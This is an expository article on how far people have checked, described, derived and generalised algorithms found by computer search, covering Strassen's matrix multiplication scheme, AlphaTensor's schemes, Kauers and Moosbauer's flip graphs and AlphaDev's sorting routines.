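# How far people have explained algorithms found by AI, from AlphaTensor to AlphaEvolve

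## What it takes to explain an algorithm that a computer search found

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for getting a result. Since 2022, a series of systems from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has found algorithms and mathematical constructions that nobody had found by hand. AlphaTensor found ways to multiply matrices with fewer multiplications, AlphaDev found short sorting routines, FunSearch found programs for problems in combinatorics, and AlphaEvolve has found results in many areas, including low-level code for AI chips. Calculation can usually confirm that such a result is correct, but explaining why it works is a separate task that people do afterwards, if at all.

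The systems differ a good deal internally but share one loop. One program proposes a candidate, and a second program, the evaluator, scores it. The system keeps the best-scoring candidates and uses them to guide what the first program proposes next. According to Chen and Jiang's *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), each move in AlphaTensor adds one multiplication to the algorithm it is building, and the reward favours algorithms that need few multiplications. In FunSearch, a language model writes programs and evaluation code tests them.

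The search keeps candidates based on the score the evaluator returns, whether or not anyone can explain why they score well. Its output may be a table of coefficients, a machine-code routine, a source program or a geometric configuration, and it need not include an explanation of why the result works.

"Explained" can mean several things, so this section separates four levels. An output is *checked* once someone has shown it to be correct, by a proof or by testing every relevant case; a good score on a sample of cases isn't enough. It is *described* once someone has restated it in a shorter or more regular form that a person can follow. The test is whether a reader can rebuild the output from the restatement without copying the original. It is *derived* once someone has reached it from principles that explain why it should exist, using an argument that could have been made before any search.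 It is *generalised* once someone has used that understanding to get new correct results beyond the case the machine found. An output doesn't have to reach these levels in order, and the line between a good description and a derivation is partly a matter of taste.

### Strassen's seven products

A method that the German mathematician Volker Strassen published in 1969 illustrates all four levels. Although a person found it, readers first saw it much as they would see a machine's output, as a list of coefficients that gives the right answer for no visible reason.

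The task is to multiply two matrices, which are square grids of numbers. Write the entries of the first 2×2 matrix A as a₁₁, a₁₂, a₂₁, a₂₂ (row, then column), those of the second matrix B in the same way with b, and those of the product with c. The schoolbook rule multiplies rows by columns, so that c₁₁ = a₁₁b₁₁ + a₁₂b₂₁, and likewise for the other three entries. That makes eight multiplications and four additions. Strassen (1969), in *Gaussian Elimination is not Optimal*, computed seven products instead:

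- p₁ = (a₁₁ + a₂₂)(b₁₁ + b₂₂)
- p₂ = (a₂₁ + a₂₂) b₁₁
- p₃ = a₁₁ (b₁₂ − b₂₂)
- p₄ = a₂₂ (b₂₁ − b₁₁)
- p₅ = (a₁₁ + a₁₂) b₂₂
- p₆ = (a₂₁ − a₁₁)(b₁₁ + b₁₂)
- p₇ = (a₁₂ − a₂₂)(b₂₁ + b₂₂)

The four entries of the answer are then sums and differences of these:

- c₁₁ = p₁ + p₄ − p₅ + p₇
- c₁₂ = p₃ + p₅
- c₂₁ = p₂ + p₄
- c₂₂ = p₁ − p₂ + p₃ + p₆

To check c₁₁, multiply out the four products that go into it:

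- p₁ = a₁₁b₁₁ + a₁₁b₂₂ + a₂₂b₁₁ + a₂₂b₂₂
- p₄ = a₂₂b₂₁ − a₂₂b₁₁
- −p₅ = −a₁₁b₂₂ − a₁₂b₂₂
- p₇ = a₁₂b₂₁ + a₁₂b₂₂ − a₂₂b₂₁ − a₂₂b₂₂

Ten of the twelve terms cancel in pairs, leaving the correct value, a₁₁b₁₁ + a₁₂b₂₁. The other three entries can be checked the same way. Strassen left this easy work to the reader with the words "one easily sees". The method was therefore verified from the day it appeared, but doing the check does not show a reader why seven products suffice.

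Strassen's method is a poor choice for a single pair of 2×2 matrices, because it uses 18 additions and subtractions, by Bläser's count, to save one multiplication. The gain comes from recursion. The expansion above never swaps an a with a b, so it stays valid when the entries are matrices, for which the order of multiplication matters. Burichenko (2015), in *Symmetries of matrix multiplication algorithms. I*, states more generally that the entries may come from any associative ring, meaning any system with addition and multiplication in which the grouping of factors doesn't matter. One can therefore cut a 4×4 matrix into four 2×2 blocks and treat the blocks as entries. Strassen's method then needs seven products of blocks, each of which takes seven multiplications, for a total of 49 where the schoolbook rule needs 64.

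Each further doubling of the size multiplies the number of multiplications by seven instead of eight. Matrices of size n = 2ᵏ therefore need 7ᵏ multiplications, which equals n raised to the power log₂7, or about 2.807, compared with an exponent of 3 for the schoolbook method. At n = 1,024, that is roughly 282 million multiplications instead of 1,074 million. The extra additions don't change the exponent, because adding two blocks takes far fewer operations than multiplying them. Strassen showed that the total number of operations, including additions, is at most 4.7 times n to the power log₂7. Jacob (2025) notes in *Strassen 2×2 Matrix Multiplication from a 3-dimensional Volume Form* that the count of 49 multiplications for 4×4 matrices stood for over 55 years, until searches, including AlphaEvolve's, reduced it to 48.

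Recursion extends the method to matrices of every size, but it isn't generalisation in the sense above. It requires only that the seven products give the right answer, and nobody has to understand why they do.

### Product terms, rank and symmetry

A *scheme* is a recipe of this kind for matrices of a fixed size, with a stated number of products. Each multiplication in it is a *product term*, which has three parts: a combination of entries of A, a combination of entries of B, and a list of the entries of C that use the result. For instance, the term p₄ multiplies a₂₂ by b₂₁ − b₁₁, and the result is added to c₁₁ and c₂₁.

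Mathematicians store all this in a three-dimensional table of numbers, called a tensor. For 2×2 matrices the table measures 4×4×4, with one cell for every choice of an a, a b and a c. A cell holds 1 if that a times that b belongs in that c, and 0 otherwise, so eight of the 64 cells hold a 1. Each product term also has a table, called a rank-one tensor, in which each cell is the product of one coefficient from each of the term's three lists. A scheme is correct exactly when the tables of its product terms add up, cell by cell, to the table for matrix multiplication. Checking a scheme therefore takes only 64 sums for 2×2 matrices and 4,096 for 4×4 matrices, even if nobody understands the scheme.

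The *tensor rank* is the smallest number of product terms needed to multiply two matrices of a given size. For 2×2 matrices it is exactly 7. Strassen's scheme uses seven terms, and in 1971 Winograd and, separately, Hopcroft and Kerr proved that six are not enough. *Neural Learning of Fast Matrix Multiplication Algorithms* (Andreini, Bernardi and colleagues, 2026) describes this history. For 3×3 matrices the exact rank is unknown, but it is at least 19 and at most 23.

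One scheme can look like many. Take any three invertible 2×2 matrices P, Q and R. Then

AB = P⁻¹ [ (P A Q⁻¹)(Q B R⁻¹) ] R,

because the inner factors cancel. Using Strassen's products on the two matrices inside the square brackets and then undoing the outer change gives another correct scheme with seven products, generally with quite different coefficients. Hans de Groote proved in *On varieties of optimal algorithms for the computation of bilinear mappings II* (1978) that every seven-product scheme for 2×2 matrices arises from Strassen's in this way. Hopcroft and Musinski (1973), in *Duality Applied to the Complexity of Matrix Multiplications and Other Bilinear Forms*, had already shown as much for arithmetic modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1.

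By De Groote's theorem, all seven-product schemes for 2×2 matrices are the same up to a change of coordinates, so explaining any one of them also explains Strassen's. This doesn't carry over to larger matrices. Andreini and colleagues report that computer searches have found thousands of 23-product schemes for 3×3 matrices that no change of coordinates can turn into one another, so an explanation of one may not apply to another.

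Some changes of coordinates only reorder the seven product terms. Such a change is a *symmetry* of the scheme, and the symmetries together form its *stabilizer*. Vladimir Burichenko counted 36 symmetries of Strassen's scheme in *On symmetries of the Strassen algorithm* (2014), or 72 with a wider notion of symmetry. All 36 leave p₁ in place and reorder only the other six terms, because p₁ is the only term whose coefficients form invertible matrices, and a change of coordinates preserves invertibility.

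Symmetry strongly suggests that a scheme has a structure worth finding, but a list of symmetries describes the scheme without explaining it. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2026), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, tabulate stabilizers for several well-known schemes and acknowledge that little is known about where they come from.

### Where the seven comes from

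According to Grochow and Moore's *Designing Strassen's Algorithm* (2017), Strassen was eliminating possibilities to prove that no seven-product scheme existed when he found one he couldn't eliminate. The editor who introduced a reprint of Strassen's paper was more careful, writing that Strassen "may have been" seeking such a proof. If the story is right, Strassen found the method by searching without an idea to guide him towards it, which would explain why the method looks the way it does.

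Better descriptions of Strassen's algorithm came quickly. Ikenmeyer and Lysikov (2017), in *Strassen's 2×2 matrix multiplication algorithm*, trace them back to diagrams Richard Brent drew in 1970 and a 1971 proof by Noël Gastinel that is much easier to follow than Strassen's formulas. In 1988 Michael Clausen went further and built the algorithm from the symmetries of a triangle. It is debatable whether this counts as a derivation. Grochow and Moore admire it but point out that it depends on a "seemingly magical property" of one particular multiplication table, and they judge that the explanations before theirs gave no conceptual reason for the number seven.

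Ikenmeyer and Lysikov's own proof uses only first-year linear algebra and works over every field, but it relies on a surprising pattern. They write A as a combination of four special matrices, built from a rotation by 120°, and B as a combination of four slightly different ones. Multiplying each of the first four by each of the second four gives a table with sixteen cells. Three cells are zero, and the other thirteen contain only seven different matrices, up to sign. Whenever a matrix occurs twice, both occurrences are in the same row or the same column, so one multiplication can serve for both, and seven multiplications are enough in total.

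Grochow and Moore's argument removes most of the surprise. Draw an equilateral triangle around the origin and let w₁, w₂ and w₃ be the vectors of length one that point to its corners. They have two useful properties. They add up to zero, and the three matrices wᵢwᵢᵀ (each holds the products of one vector's coordinates) add up to 3/2 times the identity matrix. Now take a third matrix Z whose entries are mere placeholders, and aim for the trace of ABZ, the sum of its diagonal entries. In that sum each placeholder appears multiplied by one entry of AB, so a formula for the trace contains the whole matrix product. The formula is

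tr(ABZ) = tr(A) tr(B) tr(Z) + (8/27) Σ [wᵢᵀA(wⱼ − wᵢ)] [wⱼᵀB(wₖ − wⱼ)] [wₖᵀZ(wᵢ − wₖ)],

where i, j and k each run over the three corners.

Multiplying out the brackets splits the sum into eight parts. One part equals tr(ABZ), by the second property of the triangle, and another equals −tr(A) tr(B) tr(Z), which cancels the term in front. In each of the other six parts, some corner appears only once, so summing over that corner gives zero by the first property. The formula is therefore true. There are 27 ways to choose i, j and k, but if any two are equal, one of the differences is zero and the term vanishes. That leaves the 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 choices of three different corners, which together with the term in front give seven products.

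The coefficients in this version contain √3 and look nothing like Strassen's. De Groote's theorem guarantees that it is the same scheme anyway.

This explanation may owe something to hindsight. Grochow and Moore first presented the idea in *Matrix multiplication algorithms from group orbits* (2016), where they assumed from the start that one term would stand apart and six would be copies of each other under the triangle's symmetries, then solved for the coefficients. They called this discovering the algorithm retroactively. The best evidence that the argument does more than fit the known answer is that it also works in higher dimensions. If the triangle is replaced by its analogue in n dimensions, which has n + 1 corners, the same few lines give a correct scheme for n×n matrices with (n + 1) × n × (n − 1) + 1 products, or n³ − n + 1.

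But the new schemes need more multiplications than known ones. The formula gives 25 products for 3×3 matrices, where the record has long been 23, and 61 for 4×4, where applying Strassen's algorithm recursively gives 49. Grochow and Moore also show that no other choice of vectors would make the construction competitive at larger sizes. The derivation is also less general than Strassen's algorithm, whose coefficients are all 0, 1 or −1 and work in any ring, while the triangle needs a ring that contains √3, 1/2 and 1/3. Grochow and Moore leave open whether an equally transparent proof exists without that restriction.

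In 2025 Jacob, who works at the chip maker AMD, asked why the trick is specific to 2×2 matrices. He starts from the determinant in three dimensions, which measures the signed volume that three vectors span and expands into 3! = 6 products. The 2×2 matrices form a four-dimensional space, and disregarding multiples of the identity leaves three dimensions. In that space tr(ABZ) − tr(ZBA) behaves exactly like a signed volume, so six products are enough to express it. Rearranging the factors turns it into tr(A) tr(B) tr(Z) − tr(ABZ), again with six products, and the term tr(A) tr(B) tr(Z) takes one more, for a total of seven. The argument needs a three-dimensional space because matrix multiplication involves three matrices, two inputs and one output. For n×n matrices the space has n² − 1 dimensions, which equals 3 only when n is 2.

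This was 56 years after the original paper. The delay between checking and derivation is 48 years if we count to Grochow and Moore, or 19 if we accept Clausen's construction. Useful extensions came before either. By 1973, Hopcroft and Musinski had published a scheme for multiplying a 3×2 matrix by a 2×3 matrix that combines three seven-product schemes, chosen so that each pair shares two products. This takes 21 − 6 = 15 products instead of the usual 18, and they converted it into a 15-product scheme for multiplying a 3×3 matrix by a 3×2 matrix. They could do this by knowing how the seven-product schemes vary, without knowing why they exist.

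### Two earlier outputs of machine search

Programs were producing unexplained outputs long before AlphaTensor. In 1987 the computer scientist Henry Massalin presented the superoptimizer, which looked for the shortest machine-code program that computes a given function. *Superoptimizer* (Cox, 2008) describes the method as "sheer dumb luck" because the program tries every possible sequence of instructions up to a given length and keeps those that pass its tests. Passing doesn't guarantee correctness, so a person has to check the survivors. One of Massalin's examples finds the sign of a number (−1, 0 or 1). A programmer would normally write two comparisons with branches, but Cox's version for Intel processors has three instructions and no branches. The first fills a second register with −1 if the number is negative and with 0 otherwise. The next negates the number, which also sets a one-bit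 flag to 1 unless the number was zero. The last doubles the second register and adds the flag. A positive number gives 0 + 0 + 1 = 1, zero gives 0, and a negative number gives −1 − 1 + 1 = −1. These cases cover every input, so following them verifies the routine and also gives the reader a description of it. Few people would have thought of using the flag in this way, but a competent programmer can read the finished routine in a few minutes.

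Adrian Thompson's 1996 circuit was harder to explain than Massalin's result. Thompson, then at the University of Sussex, used an evolutionary search to configure a chip that software can rewire, so that it would tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* explains that the search scored every candidate by running it on a real chip. After thousands of generations, it found a circuit that could do this without a clock, the timing signal on which digital designs normally rely. Elektor's *Circuit Shorts* (2021) recounts that some parts looked unnecessary, yet the circuit failed to work properly without them. A few of these had no wired path to the part that did the work. Davidson's *Creatures from primordial silicone*, reporting on a similar circuit that distinguished the spoken words "go" and "stop", said that Thompson "does not know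 how it works". The choice of evaluator probably accounts for much of the difference from Massalin's case. Machine instructions do what the manual says, so a reader can reason from it. Thompson's evaluator rewarded anything the silicon did, including effects that no circuit diagram records, and a test on one chip is also far from a proof.

If searches of this kind are used to design parts of a neural network or of its training procedure, such as a layer or an optimiser, the results could resemble Massalin's routines, Strassen's scheme or Thompson's circuit. Would a competent person be able to say what such a part does, why it works and when it would fail?

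## 2022: AlphaTensor's schemes for multiplying matrices

AlphaTensor produces schemes of the same kind as Strassen's. DeepMind announced the system in October 2022, when *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022) described how it works and what it had found.

### A game for one player

AlphaTensor plays a game whose position is a three-dimensional table of numbers. The starting table represents the multiplication to be carried out. On each move, the player chooses one product term, and the game subtracts that term's table from the position. The aim is to reach a table of zeros. The player loses one point per move, so shorter games score higher. A player who reaches the move limit first loses further points, based on an estimate of how many more terms the remaining table needs.

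Once the position is zero, the terms written down must add up to the starting table, so they form a correct scheme. The scheme uses one multiplication per move.

Strassen's scheme is a seven-move game, and playing his term p₁ first shows why the game is hard. The starting table for 2×2 matrices has eight non-zero cells out of 64. The table of p₁ also has eight, but only two of them match those in the starting table, so subtracting it leaves twelve. A player who judged positions by how few non-zero cells they had would reject the move, even though it is part of Strassen's solution.

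For most interesting sizes there are more than 10¹² possible moves at each step. AlphaTensor uses the same approach as AlphaZero, DeepMind's earlier program for chess, shogi and Go. A neural network suggests moves and estimates how many more are needed to finish, and a tree search tries out the suggestions before choosing one. The researchers made training examples by playing the game backwards. They picked product terms at random and added up their tables, which gave a position with a known solution. They generated five million of these, and the network also learned from its own games.

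### 47 products, but only modulo 2

A single trained system covered all sizes up to 5×5. It rediscovered Strassen's scheme, matched the known count of 23 products for 3×3 matrices, and beat the record for several other sizes. In ordinary arithmetic, it multiplied a 4×5 matrix by a 5×5 matrix with 76 products instead of 80. The researchers also combined small schemes into larger ones, which improved the results for more than 70 other sizes with dimensions up to 12. A scheme for 4×4 matrices drew the most attention. It uses 47 products, two fewer than Strassen's scheme applied twice, but works only in arithmetic modulo 2.

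In arithmetic modulo 2, 1 + 1 = 0, so all that matters is whether a number is odd or even. A scheme is therefore still correct if its terms add up to 2 in a cell that should hold 0, or to 3 in a cell that should hold 1. In ordinary arithmetic, both would be errors.

Modulo 2, 1 and −1 are the same number, so changing some of the scheme's 1s to −1s might have made it work for ordinary numbers. In the supplement to their paper, Fawzi and colleagues proved that no choice of signs works. They used a SAT solver, a program that either finds a way to satisfy a list of conditions or proves that none exists.

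Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer, mathematicians at Johannes Kepler University Linz, ran a broader test, which allows any whole-number coefficients. Kauers and Moosbauer (2022), in *Flip Graphs for Matrix Multiplication*, first look for a version of the scheme that is correct modulo 4. They replace each coefficient α by α + 2x, where x is an unknown 0 or 1. Multiplying three such coefficients gives

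αβγ + 2(xβγ + αyγ + αβz),

because every other part contains a factor of 4 and vanishes. The conditions on the unknowns are therefore linear, and linear algebra either solves them or shows that they have no solution. By then Kauers and Moosbauer had more than 100,000 schemes with 47 products, and all of them failed. A whole-number scheme that is correct in ordinary arithmetic is also correct modulo 4, so none of these schemes can come from one. This doesn't rule out a 47-product scheme for ordinary numbers that looks different modulo 2, or one that uses fractions such as 1/2, which have no counterpart there.

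Checking a 47-product scheme means computing the usual 4,096 sums, one for each cell, and confirming only that each is odd or even as required. The schoolbook method, which uses 64 products, would pass the same test. The test treats each cell separately and gives no indication of why 47 products are enough or whether 46 could be.

The researchers also ran AlphaTensor with a score that included each scheme's measured speed on a particular chip, either an Nvidia GPU or a Google TPU. Like Thompson's evaluator, this one measured a physical device, but it timed only correct schemes, so quirks of the chip could affect only their speed. The winning schemes ran faster than Strassen's applied twice, despite having the same number of multiplications and more additions. Fawzi and colleagues attribute this to the compiler, which translates a scheme into instructions for the chip and could merge the operations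 in these schemes more efficiently. This is a reasonable explanation of the schemes' speed, but it explains little about their algebra.

### A pattern that people could read

The best-explained result in the paper is a method for a simpler operation, which multiplies an n×n skew-symmetric matrix by a vector b (a list of n numbers). A matrix is skew-symmetric if swapping its rows and columns reverses every sign, so that aⱼᵢ = −aᵢⱼ and the diagonal is zero. Each entry of the product is yᵢ = aᵢ₁b₁ + … + aᵢₙbₙ. Computing these sums directly takes n(n − 1) multiplications. The new method takes (n − 1)(n + 2)/2, about half as many for large n.

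AlphaTensor found many decompositions for each of n = 3, 4, 5 and 6, but it didn't find that formula. The researchers looked through the decompositions and saw that in many of them, one factor of every product was a single matrix or vector entry. If it was a matrix entry aᵢⱼ, the other factor involved only bᵢ and bⱼ. If it was a vector entry bᵢ, the other factor involved only the matrix entries that bᵢ multiplies. They guessed that products of these two kinds would be enough for every n, and then proved it.

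The proof is short. With the signs arranged slightly differently from the paper's, the two kinds of product are

- wᵢⱼ = aᵢⱼ(bⱼ − bᵢ), for each pair i < j
- qᵢ = (aᵢ₁ + … + aᵢₙ) bᵢ, for each i

The entry aᵢⱼ is used twice, since yᵢ includes the term aᵢⱼbⱼ and yⱼ includes −aᵢⱼbᵢ. The product wᵢⱼ is the sum of these two terms, so it can be used in both places, but each time it adds an unwanted term. The unwanted term in yᵢ is −aᵢⱼbᵢ, and in yⱼ it is aᵢⱼbⱼ, which equals −aⱼᵢbⱼ. In both cases, it is minus an entry from the row times that row's own b. All the unwanted terms in row i therefore share the factor bᵢ, and the single product qᵢ cancels them together. So yᵢ is qᵢ plus every w that involves i.

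There are n(n − 1)/2 products of the first kind and n of the second, for a total of n(n + 1)/2. The w's and q's add up to zero, because each matrix entry contributes aᵢⱼ(bⱼ − bᵢ) + aᵢⱼbᵢ − aᵢⱼbⱼ = 0. Any one product is therefore minus the sum of the others and can be computed from them without multiplying. That leaves n(n + 1)/2 − 1 = (n − 1)(n + 2)/2 multiplications.

For n = 4 the formula gives 3 × 6/2 = 9 products, compared with 12 for the direct method. If we leave out w₃₄, they are:

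- w₁₂ = a₁₂(b₂ − b₁)
- w₁₃ = a₁₃(b₃ − b₁)
- w₁₄ = a₁₄(b₄ − b₁)
- w₂₃ = a₂₃(b₃ − b₂)
- w₂₄ = a₂₄(b₄ − b₂)
- q₁ = (a₁₂ + a₁₃ + a₁₄) b₁
- q₂ = (−a₁₂ + a₂₃ + a₂₄) b₂
- q₃ = (−a₁₃ − a₂₃ + a₃₄) b₃
- q₄ = (−a₁₄ − a₂₄ − a₃₄) b₄

The answer is then

- y₁ = q₁ + w₁₂ + w₁₃ + w₁₄
- y₂ = q₂ + w₁₂ + w₂₃ + w₂₄
- y₃ = −(q₁ + q₂ + q₄ + w₁₂ + w₁₄ + w₂₄)
- y₄ = −(q₁ + q₂ + q₃ + w₁₂ + w₁₃ + w₂₃)

The method is also close to the best possible. A skew-symmetric matrix has n(n − 1)/2 independent entries, and any scheme needs at least that many products, so a better scheme could save at most n − 1 more.

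The paper that announced this result also explained it at all four levels. It is less clear how new the idea was. *Fast structured matrix computations* (2016), which Fawzi and colleagues use as their comparison, had only upper bounds for the skew-symmetric case. But a very similar trick exists for symmetric matrices, where aⱼᵢ = aᵢⱼ. In *Simultaneous Matrix Multiplication by Tensor Contraction Aggregation*, Solomonik and Bläser (2026) give a method with n(n + 1)/2 products, built from terms of the form aᵢⱼ(bᵢ + bⱼ), and trace it to earlier work on symmetric tensors. That line of research predates AlphaTensor, as *Communication Lower Bounds of Bilinear Algorithms for Symmetric Tensor Contractions* (2017) already deals with algorithms that exploit symmetry. Someone who knew the symmetric trick could probably have derived most of the skew-symmetric one by changing signs.

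The researchers found a pattern in one other case, where they knew the answer in advance. In a circulant matrix, each row is the previous row shifted by one place. The discrete Fourier transform, a standard tool of signal processing, makes it possible to multiply an n × n circulant matrix by a vector with only n products. Working modulo 17 with n = 4, AlphaTensor returned coefficients that were all 1, 4, 13 or 16, which are the powers of 4 modulo 17. After reordering the columns, the researchers recognised the Fourier transform.

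The researchers had a practical reason to understand the skew-symmetric examples. Matrix multiplication schemes extend to larger sizes by recursion, but according to the supplement, this may be impossible or inefficient for other operations, in which case a person has to find the general rule. Without understanding the examples, the researchers would have had algorithms for only a few small sizes.

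### Fourteen thousand other schemes

The 4×4 schemes got no such treatment. Before AlphaTensor, the only known way to use 49 products in ordinary arithmetic was to apply Strassen's scheme twice. AlphaTensor found more than 50,000 other 49-product schemes. Fawzi and colleagues proved that at least 14,235 of them are inequivalent, meaning that no symmetry of matrix multiplication (such as a change of coordinates) turns one into another. None is equivalent to applying Strassen's scheme twice.

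To tell the schemes apart, the researchers computed quantities that such a transformation can't change. Each product term in a 4×4 scheme has three 4×4 matrices of coefficients, and the ranks of those matrices are one of these quantities. Sorting the schemes by rank gives 38 types, and a finer test separates schemes within a type. Among other statistics, the supplement reports that the schemes have between 455 and 636 non-zero coefficients, and that about 0.2% of the schemes stay the same when the three matrices in every term rotate roles.

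These figures describe the collection, but nobody could reconstruct a single scheme from them. Each scheme has been checked but not explained. How much this matters is debatable, since Strassen's scheme already shows why 49 products are enough, and there is little reason to want 14,235 separate explanations. A principle that explained why so many schemes exist would be useful, but the paper doesn't offer one.

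According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Reveals New Possibilities in Matrix Multiplication*, AlphaTensor works without human ideas about what a good algorithm looks like, so it can't explain its choices, and researchers find it hard to learn from them. This seems right about the 4×4 schemes but too strong about the skew-symmetric one, because people had skew-symmetric solutions for four consecutive sizes and could look for what those solutions had in common. The 47-product 4×4 scheme belongs to no obvious series of this kind.

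### What Kauers and Moosbauer did next

Three days after DeepMind's paper, Kauers and Moosbauer (2022) replied with a short note, *The FBHHRBNRSSSHK-Algorithm for Multiplication in ℤ₂⁵ˣ⁵*, whose title includes the initials of AlphaTensor's thirteen authors. They showed that 5×5 matrices modulo 2 can be multiplied with 95 products, one fewer than AlphaTensor's 96. They also presented a 47-product scheme for 4×4 matrices that is not equivalent to AlphaTensor's.

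Kauers and Moosbauer used a conventional search without a neural network. Quanta Magazine reports that the search, starting from AlphaTensor's 5×5 scheme, cut the number of multiplications from 96 to 95 within seconds. For 4×4 matrices, it started from the schoolbook method and took about a week. They hadn't tried that size before because they believed nobody could beat 49 multiplications, so AlphaTensor's main contribution here was arguably to show that an improvement was possible.

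The search makes small changes to a scheme that is already correct. The basic change, a flip, applies to any two product terms that share a factor. The schoolbook method for 2×2 matrices contains these two:

- a₁₁b₁₁, which goes into c₁₁
- a₁₁b₁₂, which goes into c₁₂

Both have the factor a₁₁. A flip replaces them with:

- a₁₁(b₁₁ + b₁₂), which goes into c₁₁
- a₁₁b₁₂, which goes into c₁₂ and is subtracted from c₁₁

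The first new product adds an extra a₁₁b₁₂ to c₁₁, and the second subtracts it. The scheme is still correct and has the same number of products, but it now contains the factor b₁₁ + b₁₂, which may match a factor in another term and make new flips possible.

Flips occasionally produce a scheme with an unnecessary product. For example, if a scheme contains a₁₁b₁₁, a₁₁b₁₂ and a₁₁(b₁₁ + b₁₂), the third product is the sum of the other two and doesn't need its own multiplication. Kauers and Moosbauer call removing such a product a reduction. The flip graph is the network of all correct schemes of a given size, linked by flips and reductions, with schemes that are equivalent under symmetry counted as one. The search moves through the graph at random and takes a reduction whenever one is available. For larger matrices, Kauers and Moosbauer collected 20,000 schemes with a given number of products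 before looking for schemes with one product fewer.

The counts at the end of 2022 were as follows.

| Matrices | Arithmetic | Before AlphaTensor | AlphaTensor | Kauers and Moosbauer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 by 4×4 | modulo 2 | 49 | 47 | 47 |
| 4×4 by 4×5 | modulo 2 | 64 | 63 | 60 |
| 4×4 by 4×5 | ordinary | 64 | 63 | 62 |
| 4×5 by 5×5 | ordinary | 80 | 76 | 76 |
| 5×5 by 5×5 | modulo 2 | 98 | 96 | 95 |
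| 5×5 by 5×5 | ordinary | 98 | 98 | 97 |

A random walk matched or beat AlphaTensor on every line of this table, though DeepMind (2022) may have been right to describe AlphaTensor as "surpassing the realm of human intuition". In one case, 5×5 matrices modulo 2, the walk needed AlphaTensor's result. It got only as far as 97 products from the schoolbook method, and reached 95 by starting from AlphaTensor's 96-product scheme.

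### Do flips explain the schemes?

Kauers and Moosbauer write that the flip graph offers "a new explanation for the existence of Strassen's algorithm". The claim has some merit for 2×2 matrices. Modulo 2, the connected part of the graph around the schoolbook method contains 272 schemes, and Strassen's is eight steps away. By De Groote's theorem, the graph has only one seven-product scheme, so the route must consist of seven flips and a final reduction. Each step keeps the scheme correct, so a reader can follow the route and check it. This describes Strassen's scheme well but doesn't derive it, because nothing along the way shows which flips to make or why a reduction should be possible at the end. One has to search for the route, whereas Grochow and Moore's triangle argument gives the number seven without any search.

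For larger matrices, the list of steps from the schoolbook method to a better scheme can be so long that it is no easier to follow than a table of coefficients. In the 3×3 graph, nearly 600,000 schemes lie exactly four steps from the schoolbook method, and neither they nor any closer scheme can be reduced to one with fewer products. Random walks usually get down to 23 products, but Kauers and Moosbauer had to let them run for up to ten million steps.

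Kauers and Moosbauer also prove that if reductions can be reversed, a route leads from the schoolbook method to every correct scheme. The existence of a route therefore doesn't explain why a 47-product scheme is possible. An explanation would have to show why some routes get down to 47 products. The paper leaves the most closely related questions open, including whether there is a systematic way to find reductions and what the high symmetry of some parts of the 3×3 graph means.

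The flip graph does explain why such a simple search works so well. A flip requires two terms that share a factor, and modulo 2 there are relatively few possible factors, so terms often have one in common.

Since 2022, most of the progress has been in searching for schemes. *Fast Matrix Multiplication in Small Formats* (Perminov, 2026) reviews the successors. One, from 2024, sometimes adds a product so that the walk can leave a dead end. *Flip Graphs with Symmetry and New Matrix Multiplication Schemes* (Moosbauer and Poole, 2025) combines flips with symmetry. *Exploring the Meta Flip Graph for Matrix Multiplication* (2025) also lets the walk change the size of the matrices, for example by joining two schemes into a larger one.

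Perminov's own program, which runs on anything from a laptop to a 96-core server, reduced the number of products needed for 79 formats. One of its schemes multiplies a 4×4 matrix by a 4×10 matrix with 115 products, compared with 160 for the standard method. This gives an exponent of about 2.805, just below Strassen's 2.807. Perminov also found versions of 93 known schemes that use only the coefficients −1, 0 and 1. These versions need less computation and are tidier in print, but they are no easier to understand.

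The papers that announced the two 47-product schemes give no argument for the number 47, and Kauers and Moosbauer print theirs as 47 rows of zeros and ones. The later methods that Perminov reviews all search for schemes. A derivation could still exist elsewhere in the algebra literature. It would have to show where the two saved products come from, and preferably also why all 100,000 schemes that Kauers and Moosbauer tested fail when 1 + 1 is not 0.

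## 2023: AlphaDev's sorting routines

AlphaDev, which DeepMind announced in June 2023, searched for short machine-code routines that sort a handful of numbers. Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, chose this task because these routines run extremely often. Programs that sort long lists split them into short pieces and call a small routine on each. AlphaDev's best-known discovery removes one instruction from an 18-instruction routine, and one line of algebra is enough to explain why it works.

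### A game of adding instructions

A processor works on numbers held in registers, each of which stores one number. AlphaDev's sorting routines mostly use three kinds of instruction for x86 processors, the type made by Intel and AMD. One copies a number, one compares two numbers, and one copies a number only if the last comparison had a particular result. Routines that handle lists of varying length also use jumps.

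The player starts with an empty program and adds one instruction per move. After each move, the game runs the unfinished program on test inputs and shows the player the program so far and the contents of registers and memory. The reward depends on correctness, based on how the output compares with the right answer, and on speed. For speed, the researchers either penalised each extra instruction or timed the program on real machines. AlphaDev chooses its moves as AlphaTensor does, with a neural network guiding a tree search.

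For the smallest sorts, the correctness test amounts to a proof. If a routine only copies and compares numbers, its behavior depends on their order, not their values. Three numbers have 13 possible orders, counting ties, so a routine that sorts all 13 correctly will sort any three numbers correctly. The number of orders rises to 541 for five numbers and 47,293 for seven.

A sorting network, which is a fixed sequence of compare-and-swap steps, can be tested using only zeros and ones, because a network that sorts every list of them also sorts every other list. Mankowitz and colleagues show in their supplement that this shortcut fails for machine code, where comparing and copying are separate instructions. They give a 26-instruction program that sorts every list of four zeros and ones but not 4, 3, 2, 1. They also prove that the shortcut holds if a program makes conditional copies only in certain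 circumstances. They restricted the search to such programs, which made it practical to test routines for up to eight numbers.

### What the search found

The human benchmarks for a fixed number of inputs are sorting networks, which are built from compare-and-swap steps. Each step takes four x86 instructions: a copy to preserve a value, a comparison and two conditional copies. The network for three numbers has three steps, or 12 instructions, and loading and storing the numbers takes six more. "VarSort" routines accept any number of inputs up to the number in their name.

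| Routine | Instructions, human | Instructions, AlphaDev | Time, human | Time, AlphaDev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort 3 | 18 | 17 | – | – |
| Sort 4 | 28 | 28 | – | – |
| Sort 5 | 46 | 42 | – | – |
| VarSort3 | 33 | 21 | 246,040 | 236,498 |
| VarSort4 | 66 | 37 | 294,963 | 279,339 |
| VarSort5 | 115 | 63 | 331,198 | 312,079 |

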